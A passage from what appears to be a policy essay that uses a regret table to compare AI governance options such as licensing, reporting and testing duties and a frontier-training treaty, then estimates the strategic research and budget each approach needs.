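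If the government could estimate the probability of each future, it could compare average outcomes instead. If the two futures in which rivals don't exploit the rule are equally likely, licensing has the better average only when the chance of exploitation is below about 16 per cent. The regret method is useful when nobody can say whether that chance is 5 per cent or 50.

But it doesn't remove judgement, because someone has to choose the futures and estimate the results. For example, the future in the middle column might include a catastrophe that licensing would have prevented. If that cut the result for reporting and testing from 5 to 1, the regret for reporting and testing in that column would be 9, and the government should choose licensing.

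Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the answer. Suppose someone proposes a treaty to stop all frontier training, which would score −8, 14 and −10 in the three futures. The government rejects it because its largest regret is 12. But the treaty's score of 14 in the middle column raises the regret of reporting and testing there from 5 to 9, while the largest regret of licensing is still 8. Licensing now wins, although the scores for licensing and for reporting and testing have not changed.

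Supporters of these methods can reply that the answer matters less than what people learn from looking for it. Analysts simulate thousands of futures on a computer and look for the conditions that separate good results from bad ones. In this small example, the condition is how rivals respond. If research ruled out the right-hand column, the largest regrets would be 2 for licensing and 5 for reporting and testing, and licensing would be the better choice.

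This is a good defence, and it shows that the method depends on strategic research. A computer model of thousands of futures needs rules for how companies and governments behave in each. If those rules are guesses, running the model many times doesn't make them more reliable.

### How much strategic research these approaches need

The approaches differ in what they leave for strategic researchers to find out.

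| Approach | Open strategic question | Research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality | How will developers behave as a trigger for stricter rules comes closer? | Little to begin, more before restrictive rules |
| Agreements drafted in advance | What would rival governments sign after a crisis? | A fair amount, repeated as relations change |
| Rules that expire or adjust | Who will be able to block or weaken a revision? | Little |
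| Several linked bodies | Which members would leave for a laxer body? | Some, for each body with strict rules |
| Decision-making under deep uncertainty | How would rivals respond to each design? | The most, though a rough table can come first |

Governments can begin every approach in the table before this research is finished. Reporting duties, whistleblower protection, technical hiring and review dates need hardly any of the research. Governments could adopt these four this year and lose little if they later learned they had misjudged their rivals.

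The rest is probably work for a small team. As a rough guess, five or six researchers could keep a few draft agreements up to date, interview officials about what their governments would accept and study how developers respond to each new rule. Wallsten budgets roughly $860,000 a year for each resident scholar, including visitors and other costs. At that rate, the team would cost about $4 million to $5 million a year. It could be based at an existing research centre, and the new reporting duties would give it records to study if the agency was allowed to share them.

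A team of that size might not be enough for a binding treaty between the United States and China, or for a licensing scheme that only some countries adopted. Those designs could do serious harm if rivals exploited them, as in the right-hand column of the regret table, and a scheduled review would not recover a lead that a rival had gained by then.
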